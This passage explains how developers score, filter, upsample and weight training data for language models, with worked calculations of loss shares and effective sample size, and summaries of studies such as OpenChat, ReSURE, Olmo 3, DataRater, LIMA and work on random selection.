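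A page's topic and its author's occupation also affect whether it is selected. Wettig and colleagues applied QuRating to 10 million web pages in which people and businesses describe themselves, and kept 10% of them. Selecting for required expertise kept 24% of the pages by postdoctoral researchers but only 6% of those by rappers or florists. Selecting by any of the four criteria disfavored pages about fashion and online shops. Regional differences were smaller. Selecting for writing style kept 12% of pages from Western Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia. These gaps all grew much larger when the team kept only the highest-scoring pages.

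A gap in scores between topics is not unfair in itself, because a developer may want more research and less shopping. But a classifier can give a low score to a florist's page that explains how to keep cut roses alive because of who usually writes about flowers, rather than what the page contains. The criterion also has to suit the product, since an assistant for small shops could need the pages that a filter for expertise removes.

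Filters for offensive content have related problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two lists of banned words and two toxicity classifiers. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones.

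*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) found no sign that English classifiers adapted to other languages favoured English-speaking cultures. The adapted classifiers performed about as well as classifiers built for several languages from the start. This is encouraging for languages with few graded examples, but it doesn't rule out biases that both kinds of classifier share, such as low scores for dialects. Scores also shifted in languages that the classifier had not been trained on, so using one threshold for every language could keep too much text in some and too little in others. Selecting the top fraction of text within each language would avoid this problem.

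## Turning a quality score into a weight

After scoring its conversations, a developer has to decide how the scores will affect training. Suppose graders have rated 100 of 1,000 conversations as high quality, and that all 1,000 have replies of the same length and about the same loss. With equal weights, the high-rated conversations supply 10% of the total loss. If the developer gives each of them a weight of 5 and leaves the rest at 1, they supply 36%:

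`(100 * 5) / (100 * 5 + 900 * 1) = 500 / 1,400`

Either upsampling or loss weighting can produce this share. A developer can also use the ratings to filter the conversations, label them, or train on the best ones last.

| Method | What the developer does | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops the other 900 | 100 conversations |
| Upsampling | Includes five copies of each high-rated one | 1,400 conversations, 500 of them high-rated |
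| Loss weighting | Multiplies the loss on the high-rated ones by 5 | 1,000 conversations |
| Late placement | Moves the high-rated ones to the end | 1,000 conversations, the last 100 all high-rated |
| Quality labels | Adds a marker such as "good" or "ordinary" to each | 1,000 labelled conversations |

Filtering takes the least compute, since the model trains on only a tenth of the data. It also depends most on the grader, because a small difference in score near the threshold can decide whether a conversation is dropped or counts as much as the best in the collection.

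Upsampling makes training 40% longer in this example. A developer limited to 1,000 training examples can keep the 36% share by using each high-rated conversation three or four times, for about 357 examples, and filling the other 643 with the rest of the conversations, used once each. That leaves out 257 conversations, so when the length of training is fixed, upsampling some conversations means filtering out others.

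Loss weighting leaves the data unchanged. The software stores a number with each conversation and multiplies the loss by it, so weights such as 1.37 are no harder to use than whole numbers, and different turns can have different weights. But models train on small batches of conversations, and some programs divide the loss by the sum of the weights in each batch. The weights then only matter when a batch contains both high-rated and other conversations. About 35% of random batches of 10 have no high-rated conversation, and the high-rated share of the weight averages 30% instead of 36%. With batches of one, that share would stay at 10%. Dividing by the average weight in the whole dataset avoids the problem.

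Putting the high-rated conversations at the end of training leaves the weights in the formula unchanged. These conversations still supply 10% of the loss over the whole run, but they supply all of it in the last tenth, and no training follows that could undo what the model learns from them. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so each step changes the model less. No simple formula converts a position in training into an equivalent weight, so developers have to measure the effect by experiment.

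Quality labels let the model learn from ordinary conversations without treating them as examples to follow. During training, the model learns which kinds of reply go with which label. Once the model is in use, the software adds the "good" label to every prompt.

The weight of 5 in this example is arbitrary. If graders use a scale instead of two categories, a developer can turn a score into a weight with an exponential rule:

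`weight = exp(score / beta)`

The developer chooses `beta`. When `beta` is 0.62, each extra point multiplies the weight by 5, so a conversation that scores 3 counts 25 times as much as one that scores 1. When `beta` is 2, each point multiplies the weight by only 1.65. The same scores can therefore produce almost equal weights if `beta` is large enough, or nearly exclude low-scoring conversations if it is small enough.

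### Effective sample size

Giving some conversations more weight makes the model depend on fewer examples. Effective sample size measures how much:

`effective sample size = (sum w)^2 / sum(w^2)`

In the example, this is 1,400 squared divided by (100 * 25 + 900 * 1), or about 576. The average gradient from the 1,000 weighted conversations is about as precise as one from 576 equally weighted conversations.

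If the error in each conversation's gradient has variance `v` and the errors are independent, a plain average over `n` conversations has variance `v / n`. A weighted average has variance `v * sum(w^2) / (sum w)^2`. Setting the two equal and solving for `n` gives the formula for the effective sample size.

| Weight of each high-rated conversation | Their share of the loss | Effective sample size |
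|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 931 |
| 5 | 36% | 576 |
| 10 | 53% | 331 |
| 50 | 85% | 139 |
| Others dropped | 100% | 100 |

Giving the best conversations slightly more weight reduces precision only a little. Doubling the weight of the best 100 out of 1,000 conversations nearly doubles their share of the total weight and reduces the effective sample size by only 7%. If their weight is 50, the developer still has to process all 1,000 conversations but gets little more precision than from the best 100 alone.

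A smaller effective sample size isn't always bad. The formula doesn't account for what the conversations contain, and if the other 900 are full of mistakes, a model may learn more from the 100 good ones than from all 1,000. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so 100 near-copies of one chat would count as 100 examples.

### The weight hidden in a token average

So far, all the replies have had the same length. When their lengths differ and the software averages the loss over tokens, longer replies count for more. This hidden weight multiplies any weight the developer chooses.

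Suppose the 100 high-rated replies have 2,000 tokens each and the other 900 have 200. Each high-rated reply then counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, and together they supply 53% of the loss before any weighting. A weight of 5 makes each count 50 times as much as an ordinary reply, which raises their share to 85% and lowers the effective sample size to 139. If the lengths are reversed, the high-rated replies start with only 1% of the loss, and a weight of 5 raises their share to 5%.

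Graders who reward thorough answers make the first case more likely. The developer then favours long replies twice, through the score and through the token average, and may get a much wordier model than it intended.

If the software averages by reply instead, each token in a 200-token reply has ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token reply. A developer should know which average its software uses before adding quality weights.

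### When upsampling and loss weighting differ

Researchers have often treated upsampling and loss weighting as interchangeable. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that they are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset, because five copies of a conversation add the same amount to the total gradient as one copy with its loss multiplied by 5.

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch. Suppose a batch has 10 conversations. With loss weighting, many batches have no high-rated conversation, and in the others a single one can dominate the step. With upsampling, a batch has three or four high-rated conversations on average, and only about 1% of batches have none. Both methods push the model in the same direction on average, but the steps vary more with loss weighting.

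Li and colleagues give a formula for this variation, which adds up the following over the groups of data:

`(share of the loss after weighting)^2 / share of the data`

For the example, this is 0.357^2 / 0.1 + 0.643^2 / 0.9, or about 1.73, compared with 1 for upsampling. The ratio equals 1,000 divided by the effective sample size of 576. Upsampling avoids this extra variation between steps, but it can't add information, since the dataset still has only 100 high-rated conversations. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also argues that upsampling is more stable because its updates can vary much less.

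To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained translation models on Romanian, with only 600,000 sentence pairs, and one other language, with at least 40 million. Upsampling Romanian worked faster than weighting its loss, especially when they favoured it strongly. With enough training, both methods reached the same held-out loss. But when they paired Romanian with French, strong upsampling made the model overfit the Romanian data (get worse on new Romanian text) before it had finished learning French.

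The team therefore tried upsampling only in the first half of training. They trained language models on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, using a collection with 2,733 billion English tokens and 1 billion Swahili tokens. Without upsampling, the held-out loss was 4.09 for Swahili and 2.67 for English. Upsampling throughout training lowered the Swahili loss to 3.12 but raised the English loss to 2.91. Upsampling only in the first half lowered the Swahili loss further, to 2.94, and raised the English loss less, to 2.75.

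These experiments balanced languages rather than quality, and the high-quality conversations in an English dataset have far more in common with the rest of the data than Romanian has with French. But variation between batches matters for any kind of group, so a developer who gives a few conversations very high weights can expect steadier training from upsampling, or from loss weighting with larger batches.

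Loss weighting sometimes has little effect. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) multiplied the loss on images with rare labels by factors from 1.5 to 10 and found no consistent change in accuracy on those labels. Many of the images also had common labels, which received the extra weight too. Conversations have the same problem, because extra weight for a good last answer also applies to mistakes in earlier turns unless each turn has its own weight.

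### When weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights can lose their effect if training continues long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photos of each, with weights as unequal as 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks put more photos in the class with the higher weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, most networks labelled about the same share of new photos as dogs, whatever their weights.

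This happens because a large network can eventually label every training photo correctly. When the right label's score exceeds the wrong one's by a large margin `m`, the loss is about `exp(-m)`, and multiplying it by 5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by `ln 5`, or about 1.6. The network can keep reducing its loss by increasing all the margins, and when they reach 50, a difference of 1.6 hardly matters. Mathematicians have proved that in some simple networks, the final boundary between cats and dogs depends on where the closest examples lie, not on how much each one counts. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks.

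Upsampling wouldn't solve this problem, because a copy of a photo is in the same place as the original. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing photos had a lasting effect, and so did adding a penalty for large parameters, which stops the leads from growing indefinitely. How much the weights affect the model then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, and the researchers saw no principled way to choose that strength.

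*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from later theory that weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training is limited in length. Most language models train for far less time than the networks in the cat and dog experiment. Pretraining usually uses most documents once or a few times, and supervised fine-tuning often makes two to five passes over its data. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The models with the most unequal weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

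Language also differs from photos of cats and dogs because the same text can have many correct continuations. Suppose all 1,000 conversations in the example start with the same question, and the high-rated replies begin by answering it while the others begin with "Great question!" If `p` is the probability that the model starts with the answer, the weighted loss on this choice is:

`-0.36 * ln(p) - 0.64 * ln(1 - p)`

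This is lowest when `p` is 0.36. More training can't remove the effect of the weights, because the model can't give both openings a probability of 1.

Later in a conversation, the preceding text is usually unique, so a large model that trains on a small dataset for dozens of passes could learn to predict every token with near certainty. The weights would then probably lose most of their effect, as with the photos. This is an inference from Byrd and Lipton's explanation, which they didn't test on models that generate text.

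### Labels and weights in OpenChat

The calculation also shows a limit of weighting. Even with a weight of 5 on the better conversations, the model would say "Great question!" 64% of the time. Labeling the conversations can fix this, because the model learns to open differently after each label.

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combined labels and weights in an early scheme for training on mixed-quality conversations. The team used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. About 6,000 had replies from GPT-4, and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. The team used the model that wrote the replies as a two-level quality score, weighting GPT-4's conversations at 1 and GPT-3.5's at 0.1.

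These weights raised the GPT-4 conversations' share from about 9% to 48%, assuming they were as long on average as the others. The effective sample size fell from 70,000 to about 23,000, still almost four times what keeping only the GPT-4 conversations would have left. The researchers derived the weights from the exponential rule but set the 10-to-1 ratio by hand.

They also put the source in each speaker's marker, so the model saw "GPT4" or "GPT3" before every turn. After training, they always used the GPT-4 markers. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the resulting 13-billion-parameter model to older OpenAI models, averaged over three tests.

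| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations, no weights or labels | 52.7% |
| All conversations, weights only | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| All conversations, labels only | 74.0% |
| All conversations, weights and labels | 77.3% |

Labels helped much more than weights. Using weights without labels worked worse on average than discarding the GPT-3.5 conversations, though slightly better on one of the three tests. Labels made the weaker conversations useful, presumably because the model could learn facts and skills from them without copying their style. The finished model's scores dropped sharply when the team used the GPT-3.5 markers with it.

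The judges were OpenAI models, mainly GPT-4, so part of the gain may come from a more GPT-4-like style rather than better answers. But the model also did well on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions with fixed answers. It was the only fine-tuned model of its size in the comparison to score higher than Llama 2 13B, the model it started from.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging a conversation only by which model wrote it may be too simple, since GPT-4 gave some poor answers and GPT-3.5 gave some good ones. The method also works only if the groups reliably differ in quality, because the model would learn nothing about quality from random labels.

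### ReSURE: less weight on surprising conversations

A weight can also change during training. *ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to conversations with an unusually high loss, on the theory that these are more likely to contain errors. The method needs no quality scores, but the team uses 640 good conversations to set its starting point.

Later turns are often harder to predict than earlier ones, so the software sorts the training examples by how many turns deep they go. For each depth, it keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the loss. An example keeps its full weight if its loss is no more than one standard deviation above the mean. Above that threshold, the weight is:

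`weight = exp(-(loss - threshold) / threshold)`

If the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is 1.5. An example with a loss of 2.1 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with a loss of 3.0 gets 0.37. Examples above the threshold don't affect the running mean, so a run of bad conversations can't make high losses look normal. The software also sets a minimum weight, based on the lowest 5% of weights in the current batch, so no example loses all its influence.

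Du and colleagues first tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta had already trained to chat. The table shows how a GPT-4 judge scored the model out of 10 on MT-Bench after it was trained on conversations from different collections. Without further training, it scored 7.13.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | ReSURE |
|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | 7.21 | 7.16 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.97 | 7.29 |
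| UltraChat | 6.68 | 7.32 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 | 7.83 |
| WildChat | 7.14 | 7.21 |
| OpenAssistant | 6.20 | 7.26 |

ReSURE improved the model on all six collections, while ordinary fine-tuning made it worse on four of them. On a harder test of long conversations, human raters gave the model trained with ReSURE an overall score of 3.66, compared with 3.04 for the original model and 2.98 after ordinary fine-tuning.

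However, the changing weights may explain only a small part of this improvement. When the researchers turned them off but kept the rest of the ReSURE set-up, the score with ChatAlpaca fell from 7.29 to 7.19. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 6.97, so about two-thirds of the gap between it and full ReSURE must have another cause. On the harder test of long conversations, the weights accounted for 0.06 points of a 0.77-point gap.

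Combining ReSURE with a filter worked best. On ChatAlpaca, ordinary fine-tuning on the top 75% of conversations by reward-model score gave 7.15, ReSURE on all the data gave 7.29, and ReSURE with the filter gave 7.58. The two methods probably catch different problems, since a reward model can penalise a smooth but unhelpful reply that the trained model predicts easily. Of the four models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 7B had less promising results than the others.

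A reply can have a high loss because it is wrong or because it contains something the model hasn't learned yet. If a garbled answer and a correct solution to a problem the model can't solve both have a loss of 3.0, ReSURE gives them the same reduced weight. A common misconception, stated confidently, has a low loss and keeps its full weight. The method may therefore be better for preserving a good assistant's behaviour while training on messy chats than for teaching it something new.

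### Olmo 3's upsampling rule

The Olmo 3 team combined filtering and upsampling for pretraining. It first removed three-quarters of its web documents as duplicates, so that pages would repeat only when the team chose to repeat them. It then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality score, giving 480 groups.

For each topic, the team drew a curve showing how many copies pages get at each quality level. In one example, the worst 40% of pages get no copies, and the number rises with quality until the best 5% get seven. The area under the curve is the average number of copies. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the team wants 120 billion, the area has to be 1.2. Seven copies of the top 5% contribute 0.35, which leaves 0.85 for the rest of the curve.

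After experiments, Ettinger and colleagues capped the number of copies at seven because repeating a page brings diminishing returns. The software searches for a curve that fits both this cap and the desired amount of text.

The team preferred this rule to a filter because it worked better when data was limited. Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a collection of one trillion. A filter would take one copy of the top quarter. The developer could instead take two copies of the top 5% and one copy of the next 15%, which also makes 250 billion. The second copy of the top 5% replaces the pages between the 75th and 80th percentiles. The effective sample size falls from 250 billion to about 179 billion tokens, if every token counts as a separate example.

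The team chose the topic shares by training many models with only 30 million parameters on different mixes and using the results to predict the best mix, much as Zhuang and colleagues did with quality scores. It also limited how often any source could repeat. The chosen mix of web topics had much more science and software than the web as a whole. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved the average result but worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks.

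Dividing the tokens in the final mix by the tokens available gives the average number of copies for each source.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages about maths | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
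| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A token from the maths pages therefore had about eight times the weight of an average token from the general web pages. A token from Wikipedia, which many quality classifiers use as their model of good text, had hardly more weight than that average. But weights varied widely among the general web pages, because the worst pages had no copies and the best had several.

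### Saving good data for last

The Olmo 3 team also saved some of its best data for mid-training, which used 100 billion tokens after 5.9 trillion in pretraining. A small dataset makes up a much larger share of this shorter stage. For example, one set of generated maths explanations had 0.9 billion tokens. It would have been about 0.015% of the pretraining data, but it was 0.9% of the mid-training data, about 60 times as large a share, without any of it being repeated.

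Ettinger and colleagues still filled more than a quarter of the mid-training mix with more strictly filtered web pages and PDFs, to avoid too abrupt a change from pretraining. For code, they sampled from the top 20% of quality groups, favouring the better ones. In short trials, this worked better than following the natural mix of quality or choosing only the top-scoring files.

In the talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Morcos (2026) says large models now commonly go through at least three training phases with different data. Morcos also recommends repeating good data instead of adding bad data, but only up to a threshold, which the talk doesn't quantify. Morcos runs DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so the talk is better evidence of common practice than of how well it works.

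Saving the best data for the end of training seems to contradict the language experiments of Li and colleagues, in which favouring the smaller languages early worked better than favouring them late. Repetition may explain the difference. The Romanian dataset in those experiments was small enough for a model to overfit, whereas the Olmo 3 team drew its 100 billion mid-training tokens from a collection of 2.2 trillion and repeated little of it. Two languages also have less in common than a good and a mediocre explanation of the same subject, so a model may need to start on a new language earlier.

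### Learning the weights with DataRater

All these schemes rely on someone's idea of which data is good. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead trained a model to find weights that help another model learn. They used general text rather than conversations.

The method has two loops. In the inner loop, a language model with 400 million parameters trains on batches of text. A smaller model, the DataRater, scores each text in the batch, and the software turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

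`weight_i = exp(score_i) / sum(exp(score))`

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The language model then takes a training step using these weights.

In the outer loop, the software measures the language model's loss on held-out text. It then traces back through the last two training steps to calculate how a small change in each of the DataRater's parameters would have affected that loss. It adjusts those parameters to lower the loss, and the inner loop starts again.

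For one simple training step, the effect of a text on the held-out loss is approximately:

`change in held-out loss = -learning rate * weight_i * (gradient_i · held-out gradient)`

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training the language model on the text also lowers the held-out loss, so the text should get more weight. A negative total means it should get less. The DataRater learns to predict this effect from the text itself, so it can score texts it has never seen.

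Calian and colleagues trained eight language models at a time in the inner loop and restarted them periodically, because a text that helps a model early in training may be useless later. Afterwards, they used the DataRater only as a filter, dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of C4 (a cleaned web collection), 50% of an uncleaned version of C4, and 75% of the Pile (a large and varied collection). They chose these percentages using models of 50 million parameters, and the same percentages worked best for models of up to 1 billion.

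Training a DataRater took about 58% as much computing as training one 1-billion-parameter model. In the best case, filtering with it cut the computing needed to match an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model by 46.6%, after accounting for the computing used to score the data. At that rate, filtering the data for two such models would save more computing than training the DataRater used. Across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. The gains were large for the uncleaned web data and the Pile, but small on average for the cleaned C4, where some test results got worse.

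The DataRater gave low scores to many things that people would also remove, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long tables of numbers. It also gave low scores to non-English text. The held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, and the Pile is more than 97% English, so learning another language did little to lower the loss. A developer could use the method on conversations by choosing a held-out set of good ones, but the weights would reflect any gaps in that set. If it contained no questions about tenancy law, for example, a good answer to one might get a low score because training on it would do little to lower the loss.

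## What extra weight on high-quality data does to capability

In pretraining, giving good text more weight usually improves a model if there is enough of it. The evidence on fine-tuning is more divided. Some researchers have built good assistants by fine-tuning on about a thousand carefully chosen conversations, while others found that picking ten thousand at random worked as well as selecting the same number with elaborate scores. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups mostly used different tests, models and datasets.

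### Repeating the best tenth of the web

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, asked a language model whether each page of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, would be informative for training. A page's score was the probability that the model answered "yes". They pretrained models on the top-scoring pages, or on samples chosen in other ways. Every run processed 524 billion tokens, but C4 has only 184 billion, so a model trained on all of C4 saw each page about three times, while one trained on a tenth of it saw each page about 28 times.

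The table shows results for models with 800 million parameters. "Equivalent size" is the number of parameters that a model trained on all of C4 would need to do equally well on average.

| Training text | Equivalent size | MMLU | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| A random 10% | 713 million | 41.8 | 71.5 |
| 10% chosen to cover many topics | 802 million | 42.6 | 70.6 |
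| 10% chosen by a quality classifier | 797 million | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| 10% that a small model found easiest to predict | 301 million | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| 10% with the highest chance of a "yes" | 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 78.2 |

Training on the best tenth of the pages, repeated 28 times, produced a better model than training on the whole collection. But the scoring method matters. Choosing the pages that were easiest to predict gave much worse results than choosing at random, perhaps because those pages tend to repeat common phrases.

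The figure of 1.5 billion is an extrapolation, and scores on some tests didn't improve. On GLUE, an older test of language understanding, the model trained on all of C4 and the one trained on its best tenth both scored 88.2. The models are also tiny and have a different design from most chatbots. Google used a variant of the method to give poor pages less weight when it pretrained Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, but Sachdeva and colleagues don't report how much that helped.

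Scoring also takes computing power. In one example, scoring C4 took 10 hours of processor time, and training a model on all of it took 24 hours. A model trained on only the selected pages reached the same quality with 44% less training, so scoring and training together took 23.4 hours. Scoring therefore saves almost no processor time on the first model, and the benefit comes from reusing the scores for later ones.

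### Quality against quantity

Large models need a great deal of text, and a strict filter leaves less of it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared repeating a small, good collection with using a larger, weaker one once. The large collection was RefinedWeb, and the small one was DCLM's filtered data, roughly the top 10% of RefinedWeb according to a quality classifier. With the same total number of tokens, ten passes over the small collection give the top tenth of the pages a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of zero.

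The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table shows their average score on 22 tasks after training on only the filtered data, with varying amounts of repetition. Weight decay is a penalty for large parameter values, which makes it harder for a model to fit the details of text it sees many times.

| Passes over the filtered data | Normal weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
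|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Repeating the filtered data lowered the score, but ten passes with doubled weight decay still beat a single pass over RefinedWeb. The result depends on weight decay as well as the data, so a developer who tried ten passes with normal weight decay might have concluded that the filter was too strict.

But when the filtered collection was too small for the size of the model, repeating it gave worse results than one pass over the weaker text. Fang and colleagues also expect that if data is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over the larger collection would beat many passes over the smaller, filtered one.

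They then gave pages different numbers of copies, much as the Olmo 3 team did. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 3.8 trillion. Models trained on one copy of each of the best pages averaged 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random selection. Using up to four copies of the best pages and fewer of the next best gave 46.0, so repetition had no benefit when there were plenty of good pages.

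In another trial, the team had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates. Using that data without reweighting gave a score of 34.1. Including about three copies of every page gave 40.4, and a sliding scale with up to five copies of the best pages gave 41.2. Most of the improvement came from controlling duplicates, and favouring the better pages added 0.8 points.

### Good data at the end of training

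Many developers train on their best data last. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models and found no benefit for general web text. When the filtered pages made up 10% of the training data, models averaged 41.3 if those pages were mixed in throughout and 41.0 if they came at the end. With 20%, both versions scored 41.6. Scores on MMLU differed by about a point in either direction, but all were close to the 25% that a model would get by guessing, so the differences mean little.

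Data added late in training may have more effect when it teaches a particular skill. For Llama 3, Grattafiori and colleagues found that finishing training with a small amount of high-quality maths data greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on school maths problems, but the improvement for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was negligible. They suggested that the largest model already reasoned well enough not to need training examples so similar to the test problems.

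In the more recent Olmo 3 trials, adding instruction data and worked reasoning to mid-training raised scores by about two points. Both mixes in the comparison were used late in training, so the result doesn't show whether the timing mattered. The evidence for saving good data until the end is therefore weaker than the practice's popularity suggests, at least for ordinary web pages. A separate final stage is still useful because it lets developers use data that wasn't ready when training began.

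### LIMA, AlpaGasus and DEITA

The idea that a few good conversations are enough goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and replies. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and added 50 from an older collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the replies shared the style of a helpful assistant.

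People compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65% of comparisons with an earlier OpenAI model. LIMA beat a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model wrote.

To find out why, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange replies for quality and style raised the grade by about half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no clear difference.

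Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Their best evidence came from longer conversations. They had trained LIMA only on single replies, and 45% of its turns in test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised this to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, which suggests that it learned most of this ability in pretraining.

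*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced careful human selection with ChatGPT, which rated the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,002 replies from 0 to 5. The researchers kept the 9,229 replies that scored at least 4.5, then fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset and on the full dataset. GPT-4 rated the answers of the models trained on the subset higher. People also preferred the filtered version when they compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, giving it 63 wins, 33 losses and 64 ties.

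Quantity still mattered in this experiment. Models trained on all 9,000 or so selected examples did better than models trained on 3,000 or 6,000, and it took about 6,000 to match the full dataset. LIMA used only 1,000 examples, but it was a much larger model.

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, a group of models trained on examples chosen for complexity, quality and variety. It reports that these models matched or beat the best open models of the time, which had trained on ten times as much data. By the end of 2023, developers had a strong case for putting their effort into choosing conversations well.

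### Random selection catches up

A year later, in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested selection methods on two much larger collections: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million mostly generated examples, and the English part of WildChat, with more than 440,000 conversations. They used each of six methods to pick 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They also picked 10,000 examples at random five times.

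No method consistently beat random selection by more than a point. With OpenHermes and Llama 3, the random sets averaged between 51.6 and 54.0 on the tests, while the six methods scored between 47.6 and 53.5. The largest gain over random selection was with WildChat and Qwen2, where one method beat the best random set by 0.95 points. That method takes about a week to choose 50,000 examples from a large collection.

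Xia and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for any method. Their significance test seems weak, however, because it compared scores across tasks with very different averages, which could easily hide a steady gain of two points. They also left out methods that use a stronger outside model as a judge, which they considered too expensive at this scale, so they didn't test AlpaGasus's method directly.

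The weaker model, Llama 3, did improve with a simple rule that groups conversations by topic and uses length to choose from each group. It scored 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, higher than with any random set. Qwen2 didn't improve. If the rule mostly picks long conversations, as the paper's discussion implies, 10,000 of them contain more text than 10,000 random ones, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

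Random selection still did well in studies from 2026. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five ways of choosing the most difficult examples, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was always competitive and often the best. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar failure with reasoning examples. The researchers predicted that training on the 15,607 best-structured examples would beat training on the same number chosen at random by more than 2 points. The best-structured examples gave a score of 69.5 and the random ones 69.0, while training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

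### Why random samples work

A random sample contains roughly the same mix of topics as the collection it comes from, whereas a score can favour some topics and nearly exclude others. Pandia and colleagues measured this by sorting examples into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the collection, `P`, with its share of the selection, `Q`:

`divergence = 0.5 * sum(P * ln(P / M)) + 0.5 * sum(Q * ln(Q / M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2`

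Suppose half of a collection is about coding and half about cooking. A selection with 60% coding has a divergence from the collection of 0.005, while a selection with only coding has a divergence of 0.22. In the experiments, random selection always had the lowest divergence, and models trained on selections with higher divergence generally did worse (rank correlations of -0.71 to -0.90). Size may explain some of that correlation, since a larger selection resembles the whole collection more closely and also gives the model more to learn from.

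An experiment by Xia and colleagues gives more direct evidence. When they trained Qwen2 on the 10,000 OpenHermes examples with the highest loss, it scored 55 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with about 83 when they chose examples at random. When they chose high-loss examples from each of many topic clusters, so that the selection could no longer change the mix of topics, it scored 81.

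Pandia and colleagues also tried ignoring difficulty and quality. They divided the collection into as many clusters as they wanted examples, then picked one at random from each cluster. On the multiple-choice sets, this was about as good as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many more subjects, it did better overall. With 5% of the data chosen this way, OLMo 2 7B scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for a random 5% and 62.2 for the full set.

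Random selection works less well when one or two sources dominate the collection. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, most of which came from two sources. The model averaged 44.5 on seven tests when the examples were chosen purely at random, and 47.5 when the researchers took equal numbers from each source where possible.

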